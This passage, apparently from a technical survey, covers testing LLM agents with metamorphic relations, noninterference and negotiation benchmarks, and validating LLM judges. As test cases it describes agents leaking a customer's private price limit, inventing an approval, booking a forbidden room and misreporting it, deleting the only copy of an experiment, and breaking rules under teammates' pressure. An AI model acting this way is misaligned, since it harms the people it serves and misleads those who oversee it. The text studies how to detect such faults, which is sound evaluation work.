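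Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in a review also called *Metamorphic Testing*, give the general definition. Let $f$ be the function that a program $P$ is supposed to compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of two or more inputs and their correct outputs:

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n, f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)), \qquad n \geq 2.$$

The tester starts with a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs $P$ on both and checks whether $R$ holds for the outputs. "Necessary" means that the property follows logically from what $f$ is, so a violation proves that the program has a fault, although a pass does not prove that the program is correct.

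*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sine function. Few people know whether $-0.5365$ is the right value for $\sin(12)$, but a correct program must return the same value for $12$ and $\pi - 12$ because $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$. A program that returned 0 for every input would also pass this test.

The relation can also be an inequality. In an example from Segura and colleagues, a search engine should not find more pages for "metamorphic testing" than for "metamorphic". The 2018 review reports that one simple relation helped researchers find over 100 faults in two widely used C compilers.

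### From equal answers to equal end states

Requiring identical text would fail nearly every pair of agent runs, so Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, compares end states instead. The tester rewords a request without changing what it asks for, for instance by using synonyms, changing the date format or listing the constraints in another order. Let $v$ be a program that returns 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S$ and $S'$ be the final states after the original and the reworded request. The relation is then

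$$v(S) = v(S').$$

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and reworded the requests to different degrees. At each level of rewording, each model attempted every task twice in each of two agent designs, both with and without simulated tool failures, for a total of 160 runs per model. Gemini passed 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% at the hardest level, which also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 95% to 88.8%.

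For Gemini, the drop means 19 failures instead of 5. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so two tasks that became hard to understand could explain all 14 additional failures. Gupta doesn't report results for individual tasks. The experiment shows that rewording can make these agents fail, but the size of the drop is weak evidence about other tasks or current models.

A bigger problem for finding hidden failures is that the relation compares two verdicts from $v$, so it can't detect anything $v$ doesn't check. Suppose $v$ checks only that a hotel booking exists. If the agent books a refundable room for one wording of the request and a non-refundable room for another, both runs score 1 and the relation holds. Comparing the refund terms in the two booking records would expose the difference, even if the tester didn't know which terms the customer wanted.

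de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, compare written solutions rather than end states. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions each. One version left the problem unchanged. Others paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened or shortened it, or presented it as an academic or a business problem. The eighth added a contrast with a different scenario. To score a solution, they converted it and a reference solution into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and measured how similar these were. They called a result stable if the new version changed the score by less than 0.05.

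Between 27.0% of results (gpt-oss-20b) and 79.6% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) were stable. De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that within a model family, the smaller model is the more robust one. Their own stability rates support this in only one of the three families with two sizes:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

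It is also unclear how much of the instability comes from the rewording. The researchers ran each version once, at a setting that makes models choose their words partly at random, so some scores would have changed even if the problem had not. The unchanged version could have been used to measure this noise, but the published rates appear to combine that version with the other seven. The rates fit 152 cases per model, which is 19 problems times eight versions.

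The score also has a weakness, since a solution that ends in the wrong number can still closely resemble the reference. Only the version with the added contrast lowered every model's average score, and de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

### Relations for conversations

Changing a conversation is harder than rewording a request, because the meaning of a message depends on the messages before it. In *MORTAR*, Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024) ran tests in which they shuffled, dropped and repeated a user's questions in dialogues with an assistant about a short story. Moving "How old is he?" from after a question about Alex to after one about Bob changes the right answer.

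Before comparing answers, their program therefore has a language model rewrite the question so that it stands alone, as "How old is Alex?" or "How old is Bob?". The program then measures how similar the two rewritten questions are and how similar a model's answers to them are, and averages the two scores. If the average is high enough, the assistant must give the same answer as in the original dialogue; otherwise, it must give a different one.

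Guo and colleagues applied this to eight models and 500 dialogues. GPT-5 answered 94.2% of the original questions correctly, including every question in 229 dialogues. The altered versions of those 229 dialogues still produced 4,263 violations. One answer can break several relations, so violations can outnumber wrong answers. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 120 violations from the whole experiment and confirmed only 75.8% as real errors. Even so, the altered versions revealed many faults in dialogues where GPT-5 had answered every original question correctly.

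The same approach can apply to agents that interact with each other. The table lists the relations that these three studies tested, followed by four constructed ones for negotiations.

| What the tester changes | What should stay the same | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a request | Whether the end state meets the goal | Gupta, with single agents |
| The wording of a problem or the order of its facts | The quality of the solution | de Zarzà and colleagues, with single models |
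| The order and number of earlier questions | The answer, if the question still means the same | Guo and colleagues, with an assistant and a scripted user |
| The order in which offers appear | How often the buyer's agent picks each offer | Constructed |
| The agents' names | The terms of the deal | Constructed |
| Which agent takes which side in a symmetric negotiation | Each agent's average share | Constructed |
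| A secret that should not affect the other side | The other side's offers | Constructed |

Segura and colleagues note that a relation can have preconditions, and the constructed relations need them. Reordering a list of offers is a fair test only if the order carries no information, so it is not fair when the customer asked for the cheapest first. Renaming "Agent 1" to "Agent 2" should change nothing, but replacing a well-known hotel chain's name with an unfamiliar one gives the buyer a reason to be cautious.

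Suppose two travellers' agents with identical instructions have to split the cost of a shared room. Swapping their roles is a symmetric change, unlike swapping the roles of a hotel and its customer, who want different things. If the agent that speaks first usually pays less, its advantage may come from speaking first rather than from a fault in the other agent. The tester should therefore let each agent speak first equally often before comparing their shares.

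Paraphrasing a negotiation message is riskier than paraphrasing a request. "The price is $190" and "we could do $190" name the same figure, but the second suggests the seller might accept less. A buyer's agent that bids lower after reading it has not necessarily done anything wrong.

### Why one trace cannot show that a secret made no difference

Suppose one hotel agent always quotes $190, while another has found out the customer's private limit and always quotes $10 below it. When the limit is $200, both quote $190 and their traces can be identical. Any rule or judge that reads only that trace, however careful, must then give both agents the same verdict, even though only one used the secret.

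Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" in 2008 for requirements that relate several executions of a system (Finkbeiner, 2023, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). A trace property applies to each trace separately, while a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces a system can produce.

A much-studied example is noninterference, which Finkbeiner traces to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. It requires that whatever a high-security user does, a low-security observer sees exactly what it would have seen if that user had done nothing. In the hotel negotiation, the secret is the customer's limit and the observer is the hotel's agent. We can see that agent's offers, but not directly what it has learned.

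A related requirement has a short formula. For any two runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$, if the public inputs $l$ are the same, then everything the observer sees, $o$, must be the same throughout:

$$\forall \pi.\, \forall \pi'.\; (l_\pi \leftrightarrow l_{\pi'}) \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,(o_\pi \leftrightarrow o_{\pi'}).$$

For a deterministic program, two runs are enough to prove a violation. But a language model's output varies randomly, so two negotiations with the same limit can differ, and an agent that leaks nothing would violate the formula.

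Finkbeiner also describes generalized noninterference, which allows for nondeterminism. Let $h(\pi)$ be the secret in run $\pi$, and $p(\pi)$ everything public in it, including what the observer sees. Then for any two runs $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ there must be a run $\pi_3$ with

$$h(\pi_3) = h(\pi_1) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\pi_3) = p(\pi_2).$$

This condition requires that the secret from one run and everything public from another can occur together in some possible run. If the hotel's agent can quote $190 to a customer whose limit is $200, it must also be possible for it to quote $190 when the limit is $250.

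This version is hard to test, because a required combination that is missing from 100 runs might appear in the 101st. The formula also doesn't account for how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the hotel's agent quotes $190 in 90% of runs when the limit is $200 but in only 10% when the limit is $250, and otherwise quotes $230. Both quotes are possible under both limits, so the formula holds, but anyone who sees the quote can make a good guess at the limit.

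For agents, a more useful requirement is that the secret leave the probabilities unchanged:

$$P(\text{offers} \mid \text{limit} = 200) = P(\text{offers} \mid \text{limit} = 250).$$

A tester can estimate both sides by running the negotiation many times with each limit.

### Which offers may depend on the limit

This requirement is too strict if it covers the whole negotiation. Suppose the tester compares runs with limits of $200 and $160 and finds that the hotel's later offers are lower with the $160 limit. That doesn't show a leak, because the limit can affect the hotel's offers through ordinary bargaining. A buyer's agent that can pay at most $160 has to turn down $190 and bid lower, and the hotel's agent responds to that bid.

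A quote of $190 is affordable under both the $200 and $250 limits, so comparing them removes the most obvious innocent explanation for a difference in price. But a customer who would pay $250 loses more if the talks fail, so the agent may reasonably settle sooner and at a higher price. A final price that rises with the limit is therefore a reason to read the traces, but not proof of a leak.

The relation is safe only for offers the hotel makes before the buyer's agent has bid or rejected a price. Until then, the buyer's agent doesn't need to send anything that depends on the limit.

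In the constructed hotel booking, the buyer's agent never bids, so the relation covers both of the hotel's prices. If the opening quote at event 1 rises with the buyer's limit, the limit leaked before the hotel named a price, perhaps because the buyer's agent entered it as the maximum price in its search. The $195 price at event 3 comes after the buyer's agent has revealed its limit. With a limit of $250, the same careless agent would reveal $250, and the hotel's agent might ask for $240. A sound agent's message at event 2 would not depend on the limit, so the hotel's next price would not either.

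The main advantage over a rule about messages is that nobody has to predict how the agent will word the leak. The comparison works equally well whether the agent says "my limit is $200", gives a broad hint, or answers a series of yes-or-no questions. However, it detects the leak only if the hotel's agent changes its offers based on what it learns.

Many buyers' agents will bid straight after the opening quote. The restriction then leaves only that quote to compare, so a leak later in the conversation goes undetected.

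One way around this is to vary a secret that has no proper role in the bargaining. In half of the runs, the tester could tell the buyer's agent that the customer is travelling for a medical appointment, and in the other half for a concert, with the same dates, room and budget. All of the hotel's offers should then have the same distribution in both halves, however long the negotiation lasts. But this only tests whether the agent protects the reason for the trip, and an agent might guard medical information carefully and still reveal the price limit.

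### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose a buyer's agent chooses between two similar offers and picks offer A 80% of the time. Two runs disagree if one picks A and the other picks B, which happens in

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

of pairs. A test that compared one run with one follow-up run and flagged every mismatch would have a false-alarm rate of 32% for an agent with no fault.

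Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs even if the model always chooses the most probable next word, because of differences in software and hardware. Turning the randomness off would also mean testing the agent under conditions its users may never see.

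The tester should compare two groups of runs instead. Suppose the buyer's agent picks offer A in 40 of 50 runs when A comes first in the list, and in 28 of 50 when it comes second. Both offers are acceptable, so no single run contains a fault. Across all 100 runs, the agent picked A 68% of the time. A two-proportion test divides the difference between the groups by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

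$$z = \frac{0.80 - 0.56}{\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32 \times \left(\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}\right)}} \approx 2.6.$$

If the order made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 1% of such experiments. So the order probably affects the choice, and a hotel could gain customers just by getting to the top of the list. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 42 percentage points.

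Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. The tester needs about 290 runs with each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing prices can take fewer runs if the effect is strong. For example, the tester might collect five opening quotes with each limit and find that all ten differ and that every quote with the higher limit is above every quote with the lower one. There are 252 ways to divide ten quotes into two groups of five, and only two put the five highest quotes in one group, so chance alone would produce such a split less than 1% of the time.

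Two mistakes can make such results look stronger than they are. A tester who checks 20 independent relations at the 5% threshold has a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm, even if the agent is sound. The threshold should be stricter when there are many relations, or the tester should repeat the test for any relation that fails.

The other mistake is to treat related runs as independent. In *ReliabilityBench*, the 160 runs at each level come from the same 20 tasks, so two unclear tasks could produce the whole drop for Gemini. Treating the runs as independent would make that drop look convincing, with a $z$ of about 3. Running more tasks would have given better evidence than running each task more times.

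Many interactions don't end in a single choice or price that a tester can count. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) measure the agreement between whole traces to predict whether a run will succeed. One of their measures divides the number of action types that appear in both runs by the number that appear in either. If one agent searches, asks its customer and books, and another only searches and books, they share two of three types and score 0.67. For another measure, an LLM judge reads both traces and decides whether they reached the same outcome.

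In tests with five models, these two usually ranked among the best measures of agreement, although no method was reliable for every model and kind of task. Comparing action types ignores the details of each call, so booking a refundable room and booking a non-refundable one count as the same action.

A metamorphic test could also use such measures. The tester would compare how well runs with the same limit agree with how well runs with different limits agree. Lower agreement between runs with different limits would show that the limit affects the agents' behaviour, but not whether the effect is legitimate.

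### Wrong relations and faults that every run shares

A violation proves a fault only if the relation must always hold, and relations about language often have exceptions. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models using 36 relations, such as the rule that a paraphrase should not change the answer. On average, 18% of tests failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

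If those 937 were typical, roughly 7% of all the tests were false alarms. Guo and colleagues' figures imply about the same share, since 30% of their comparisons failed on average and about a quarter of the failures they checked were false alarms.

Cho and colleagues attribute most false alarms to the difficulty of applying metamorphic testing to language, and found that using a language model to rewrite the inputs didn't remove them. Some relations did much better than others, exposing many failures with few false alarms, so it makes sense to review a sample of each relation's failures and drop the poor relations. This review doesn't show how many faults a relation misses, which testers can measure only by planting faults.

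Comparing related runs will predictably miss some faults because they affect both runs in the same way. The program that returns 0 for every sine passes for this reason, and so can an agent that takes over the other side's role in every run. In the hotel example, changing the limit from $200 to $250 could expose the leak, but it might not reveal that the buyer's agent invented an approval, booked the wrong room and misreported it if the agent did so under both limits.

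The tester can check for some of these faults by requiring the two runs to differ, as Guo and colleagues do when they require a new answer after a question's meaning changes. For the hotel booking, the tester could have the customer approve the offer in one set of runs and refuse it in another. An agent that invents approvals would book in both sets, when it should book only after an approval. To test the final report, the tester could make the only available room refundable in one set and non-refundable in the other, tell the buyer's agent that either is acceptable, and check that its report changes too.

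Lost roles are harder to expose this way. The tester could change what the customer wants, for instance by making Wi-Fi essential in one set of runs and worthless in the other, and check whether the deal changes. But echoing tends to start several turns into a conversation. By then the customer's agent may already have settled whether the deal includes Wi-Fi, so the deals would differ as they should even if the agent later lost its role.

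## What can be checked when each agent's private goals are known?

Unlike the parties to a real negotiation, the designer of a test knows both sides' limits, having set them. The designer also decides what each agent knows and which facts are secret, so a program can work out how good a deal was for each side and whether a particular fact reached the agent that needed it.

### How much of the gain did each side keep?

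A reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. In the hotel booking these are $200 and $120, so the bargaining range is $80 wide, and any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) splits this gain at the agreed price $p$. If $b$ is the buyer's reservation price and $s$ the seller's,

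$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{b-p}{b-s}, \qquad \text{seller's share} = \frac{p-s}{b-s}.$$

At $195, the buyer keeps $5 of the $80, about 6%. At the opening quote of $190, it would have kept $10, so the leak cost the customer half of that gain. Even the 6% overstates the benefit, because the $200 limit was for a refundable room and the agent booked a room that the customer had ruled out at any price.

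Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, scored 13 language-model agents in this way. Each agent bargained over the price of one item in the same 1,800 negotiations. Its opponent was a program with a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance that the agent couldn't see. When a deal was possible, the agent's average share of the range breaks down as

$$\text{average share} = \text{agreement rate} \times \text{average share in agreed deals}.$$

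An agent that closes every deal but keeps only 30% of the range scores 0.30, while one that closes 90% and keeps half scores 0.45. A benchmark that counts deals would rank the first agent higher. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models closed nearly all the feasible deals but differed in how much they kept and how well they obeyed their constraints. Their benchmark also includes negotiations where the seller's minimum is above the buyer's limit, so any agreement is a mistake.

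A low share can have several causes. A breach of mandate is a deal or action that the principal did not authorise, such as paying $201 or booking without approval. A program can detect a breach from the instructions and the trace, even when the price is good. A poor deal is within the mandate but worse than the agent could have got with what it knew, such as paying $195 for a refundable room that the hotel had already offered for $190.

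A sensible decision can have an unlucky result. Suppose the customer will pay up to $200 for a room, and the buyer's agent turns down a quote of $190 and bids $160. Hotels accept such a bid 80% of the time and otherwise sell the room to someone else. The bid is worth $0.8 \times 40 = 32$ dollars on average, compared with $10 for accepting the quote, but in one run out of five the customer ends up with no room and the agent scores zero.

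A single poor result could come from bad luck or bad bargaining, so Zhang and colleagues calculate the best possible strategy against their scripted opponent and compare the agent's average result with that strategy's. They also rerun the negotiations, giving the agent either the best estimate of the opponent's private details that the offers and messages support or the details themselves. If the estimate improves the agent's results, the agent had been inferring those details poorly. Any further improvement from the exact details comes from information that even perfect reasoning could not have recovered from the offers and messages. If the agent still does much worse than the best strategy when it has the exact details, it failed to act on what it knew. The calculated strategy is the best only against that script, and a real hotel might respond differently.

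How long agents take to agree can also matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) counts rounds and reduces the gain from a deal for each one, because its theoretical benchmark predicts that rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile.

### Contracts that both sides could have improved

When a negotiation covers more than price, a contract can be valid and still waste value. Suppose the customer now prefers a refundable room but doesn't insist on one. A refundable room is worth $200 a night to the customer and a non-refundable one $160. The hotel's minimum is $120 for a refundable room and $110 for a non-refundable one.

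| Contract | Customer's gain | Hotel's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable at $150 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Refundable at $175 | $25 | $55 | $80 |
| Refundable at $195 | $5 | $75 | $80 |

If the agents settle on a non-refundable room at $150, both gain and both can file matching records. But both would have gained more from a refundable room at any price between $160 and $190. The contract is Pareto-inefficient, meaning that another feasible contract would make at least one side better off and neither worse off. In the private-information study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, 73 of 175 contracts were also Pareto-inefficient.

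Checking for Pareto efficiency doesn't measure fairness. A refundable room at $195 is Pareto-efficient because any lower price would hurt the hotel, but the customer gains almost nothing. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports both inefficient and lopsided contracts across 160 negotiation tasks. Claude's contracts were at or near the efficient frontier only 21.2% of the time, and many of those were lopsided. GPT-5.4's were at or near it 14.5% of the time. Each model reached contracts that were both efficient and fair in roughly 8% of cases.

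These calculations cover only the terms in the designer's formula. In a safety test from the same study, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause, such as a right to refunds for a century, into the contract's free text. A formula based on price would rate this as an excellent deal for the seller.

### Were the moves sensible?

Evaluators who know each agent's preferences can also judge individual offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-235B play both sides of car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for the terms, and its score ran from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). In some conditions, one or both agents got a ranked list of the other's priorities.

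The list didn't reliably help the agent that had it. Across 100 negotiations in which only the seller had a list, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so the evidence that the list hurt the seller is weaker.

To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues measured two things each time an agent revised its offer:

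$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\, d_f\,\Delta_f), \qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

The concession $c$ is the sum of the changes $\Delta_f$ in the direction $d_f$ that, according to its written reasoning, the agent believes the other side wants. The own gain $g$ is the average change on the agent's $K$ most important terms, with changes counted as positive when they go in the direction its weights $\theta_k$ favour. Suppose the hotel customer cares most about two terms, price and refundability. If the buyer's agent raises its bid by $10, an eighth of the range, and asks for a refundable room in return, its own gain is $(-0.125 + 1)/2 \approx 0.44$. If it raises the bid without asking for anything, its own gain is about $-0.06$.

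In the car sales, an agent's own gain was usually near zero or negative when it conceded. That alone doesn't prove bad bargaining, because the other side might repay the concession in its next message. But sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it, within $1,000 on average. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed either side's weights.

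Requiring each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer didn't help. Among informed agents, the average distance from the efficient frontier was 0.053 without this requirement and 0.058 with it, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. More of these offers would have passed a check that every concession comes with a request, even though the contracts were no better.

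*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests simpler checks on messages, using rules that software could enforce over A2A, a standard for communication between agents. The software rejects messages that break the protocol, such as an offer with the wrong turn number. It also flags, but still delivers, any offer that is worse for the sender than their previous one. That flag can't count as a fault, because an ordinary concession triggers it, such as a buyer raising a bid from $150 to $160. TERMS-Bench even requires each new offer to move towards the other side.

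Tests of the system used two small Llama models and a task in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally yields 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields the maximum of 400. Without a protocol, successful agreements averaged about 75% of the maximum with either model, the same as an equal split. With the protocol and the checks, the average was 78% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger. The checks added little, since the larger model averaged 84% with the protocol alone.

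A sealed auction showed the clearest gap between result and conduct. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always the best policy. In all 30 auctions with each model, the item went to the bidder who valued it most, at 90. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. Against a rival bid of 80, the bid of 75 would have lost the item, and against a rival bid of 95, the bid of 100 would have won it at a loss of 5.

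### Planting information and following it

A tester can also give one agent a piece of information and track how it spreads. A fact that others need should reach them, a false statement should not mislead them, and a secret should not leak. Testing for leaks this way is easier than testing noninterference, because a single trace that shows the secret leaking is enough to prove a failure. A distinctive secret makes the evidence clearer. A buyer's private limit of $197.43 is unlikely to appear in a message to the hotel by accident, whereas $200 might. A search for the exact figure would still miss a paraphrase.

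*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 such tasks for teams of two to six agents in software engineering, data engineering and IT operations. In one, a configuration agent passes on the name of a verified software image, and a security agent names a different one. The last agent writes a complete, valid deployment file that would pass a format check but omits the verified image.

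The benchmark has four probes:

| What the tester plants | Score | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm rule for one agent, which its teammates then press it to break | Share of its turns that break the rule | LLM judge |
| An identifier that must reach the last agent | Deepest layer of the team it reaches, divided by the number of the last layer | Exact text search |
| A false statement in one agent's context | Share of exposed responses that treat it as true | LLM judge |
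| Private identifiers from an earlier task | Share that appear in the next task's output | Exact text search |

Four models took all the tasks. A higher figure is better for the identifier and worse for the others.

| Model | Rule broken | Identifier's reach | False statement adopted | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4% | 80.3% | 17.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5% | 84.5% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
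| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9% | 94.0% | 20.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 62.6% | 40.3% | 4.9% |

Mazumder and colleagues conclude that no model is best at everything, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences in leaks is significant, and neither are the differences in false beliefs among GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Qwen's lead over each of the other three models in passing on the identifier is significant.

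How far the identifier travelled depended heavily on how the agents were connected. With GPT-4.1 mini, it reached nearly the full depth of teams where every agent could write to every other, but on average only half the depth of teams where several agents reported to one. An agent that merges several reports tends to drop details that only one of them mentions. Across the models, teams that merged reports this way lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often per handoff as simple chains did. But each task had its own team structure, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

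The two scores that rely on a judge are less certain. For example, one false statement was that two services communicate on port 8080. An agent asked whether the traffic on that port went both ways, and the two human reviewers disagreed about whether the agent had accepted the claim. It was finally labeled as having accepted it, because it was planning firewall rules for the port.

When GPT-4.1 mini was tested as a judge against one reviewer's labels on 182 cases, it missed 19 broken rules and raised four false alarms. If broken rules were a minority of the sample, the published agreement figures imply that it found only 27 of 46, a recall of 59%. For false statements, its recall was about 88% and its false-alarm rate about 17%. The scores in the table came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the published comparisons don't include its agreement with the reviewers. If its false-alarm rate for false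 statements was also about 17%, false alarms could account for much of the 18% to 22% adoption rate of the three better models.

Mazumder and colleagues did not test whether these scores correlate with task success. The deployment file shows that a planted fact can disappear from a valid product, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens in runs that would pass.

### Do collaboration scores and results diverge?

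Other studies score both collaboration and task completion. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko et al., 2026) distributes tools across a network in which each agent sees only its own tools and its immediate neighbours. Each tool's output depends on a secret key, so an agent can't guess the output and has to find the tool's owner. The collaboration score is the average of three rates: the share of required remote tools that the agents asked for, the share that returned a result, and the share whose result they used correctly.

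Task completion and collaboration scores rank the methods differently. Sending every request to all neighbours completed 40.6% of tasks, with a collaboration score of 68.7. GraphHarness, the researchers' own method, completed more tasks (53.7%) but had a lower collaboration score (58.1). A small model trained on examples of good collaboration completed 0.8% of tasks, with a collaboration score of 48.0.

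This divergence comes from failed runs. To get the right final answer, agents must have found and used every remote tool, so a successful run should score close to 100. On that assumption, the average score in failed runs was

$$\frac{68.7 - 40.6}{1 - 0.406} \approx 47 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{58.1 - 53.7}{1 - 0.537} \approx 10$$

for sending to all neighbours and for GraphHarness, respectively. The score therefore gives partial credit for failures and can't expose a hidden failure. A separate efficiency score can differ between successful runs, and sending requests to everyone scored 45.7 on it, compared with 71.5 for GraphHarness. If the requests contained private data, the wasted messages would also be leaks.

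*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found that teams with nearly equal rewards can differ in how often their agents clash and lose turns. The agents are programs that learn from a shared reward, not language models. In the main test, agents choose jobs on a map, and if two choose the same one, the nearer agent gets it and the other loses a turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between training methods, the two teams' total rewards were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other, and in 31, one team had at least twice as many clashes.

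Clashes may not matter if the reward stays the same. When Cardei and colleagues penalised clashes during training, they fell by 4% to 22%, depending on the method, but the task reward changed by less than 0.4%, so the clashes were mostly harmless in that setting. A low rate of interference can also be a bad sign. In a simulated warehouse, one team almost never blocked its own members' movements but made only 0.12 deliveries per run, while another blocked its members 14 times as often and made 2.7.

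*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) adapts four experiments from research on human teams: trading parts to fill orders, investing in a private or shared fund, pooling clues to choose a candidate, and guiding a partner along a map. In the trading game, GPT-5.5 agents accepted 14% of offers when they couldn't see one another's progress and 55% when they could, but their average wealth fell slightly, from 335 to 331. In the investment game, agents given instructions based on theories of teamwork cooperated less in groups of nine than in groups of three, whichever of the four models they used. Average wealth also fell for three of the models, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet's nearly tripled, from 5,143 to 15,005. The agents' stated confidence in their shared understanding rose slightly for three models and stayed the same for the fourth, so it didn't indicate how much they cooperated.

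Process and outcome diverged for GPT-5.5 in the trading game and for Claude in the investment game, but the individual figures are weak evidence. In the candidate task, every accuracy is 0, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, which is what three votes in a single run would produce. Whether a choice counts as a failure also depends on the agents' goals. In one run of the investment game, the agents communicated well and agreed to invest privately, which Chen and colleagues count as a failure because the group earned less. If each agent had its own principal and instructions to avoid risk, the same choice could be loyal to that principal.

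### What real principals leave unsaid

Customers may say "at most $200, refundable if possible", but they rarely say how much refundability is worth to them. Whether a contract is efficient can depend on that figure. In the two-issue example, a refundable room was worth $40 more to the customer. If it were worth only $5 more, the non-refundable room at $150 would be efficient, because refundability would cost the hotel more than $5. A tester who guesses the figure may flag an efficient contract or pass an inefficient one.

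What an agent may withhold also depends on its mandate, so each planted fact needs a list of who should and should not receive it. The hotel's agent should keep its minimum price private, but the buyer's agent should tell its customer that the room is non-refundable. AgentCollabBench can treat every lost identifier as a failure because its agents are on the same team.

In deployment, the buyer's side can still check the booking against its own instructions and calculate that the customer gained at most $5. It can't calculate the 6%, because it doesn't know the hotel's minimum. Results from test environments are only a partial substitute. The opponents in TERMS-Bench follow a script. DecArena's tools are artificial, and its agents have no reason to deceive one another. The models in AgentCollabBench are small, and some are well over a year old. The failure rates in these tests may be very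 different from those of a current agent dealing with a real hotel.

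## How far can a model be trusted to judge what rules cannot state?

Some requirements depend on what messages mean, such as that an agent keep its role, avoid hinting at secrets and take a colleague's objection seriously. Suppose the hotel customer also had a reviewing agent, which objected before event 5 that the room was non-refundable. The buyer's agent might reply, "Good point, but the price is fair, so let's go ahead." A rule can confirm that a reply followed the objection, but a reader has to judge whether the agent considered the refund terms. Developers rarely have enough people to read thousands of traces, so they often use an LLM judge.

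A model that reads agent runs can also find faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for unsafe actions in 2,518 runs. In one run that passed its task, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment. A keyword search missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions they report. The two models they used disagreed more about unsafe actions than about other questions, so the count is uncertain.

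### Setting up and validating a judge

The developer chooses what the judge reads, what question it answers and what form the answer takes. The judge may read only the final report, or the whole trace along with the policy and the booking record. The question may be open or split into rubric items. A pass or fail is enough for a score, but a verdict that cites evidence is easier for a person to check.

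*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that can search the whole trace. To report a violation, it must cite the tool call, the clause that the call breached and a short reason. It doesn't know which model ran the agent. A separate program looks for violations it can prove. If $M$ is 1 when the program finds one and $J$ is 1 when the judge reports one, the combined verdict is

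$$\hat{Y} = M + (1 - M)\,J.$$

The judge can add violations to the program's list but can't remove any. In the hotel booking, a program would determine whether the approval existed, and the judge would decide questions such as whether "I would struggle to go much above $190" reveals the limit.

To validate a judge, the developer has people label a sample of traces without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares the labels with the verdicts to calculate the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because those runs contain the failures it missed. Running the judge twice on the same trace is much less work, but it measures only consistency.

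### A judge can be consistent and wrong

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and had GPT-4.1 mini judge each transcript twice. The two verdicts matched in 98.2% of runs, but the judge agreed with the benchmark's own score in only 56.2%. Nearly all the disagreement came from the judge passing runs that the benchmark failed, which it did in 929 of 1,007 cases.

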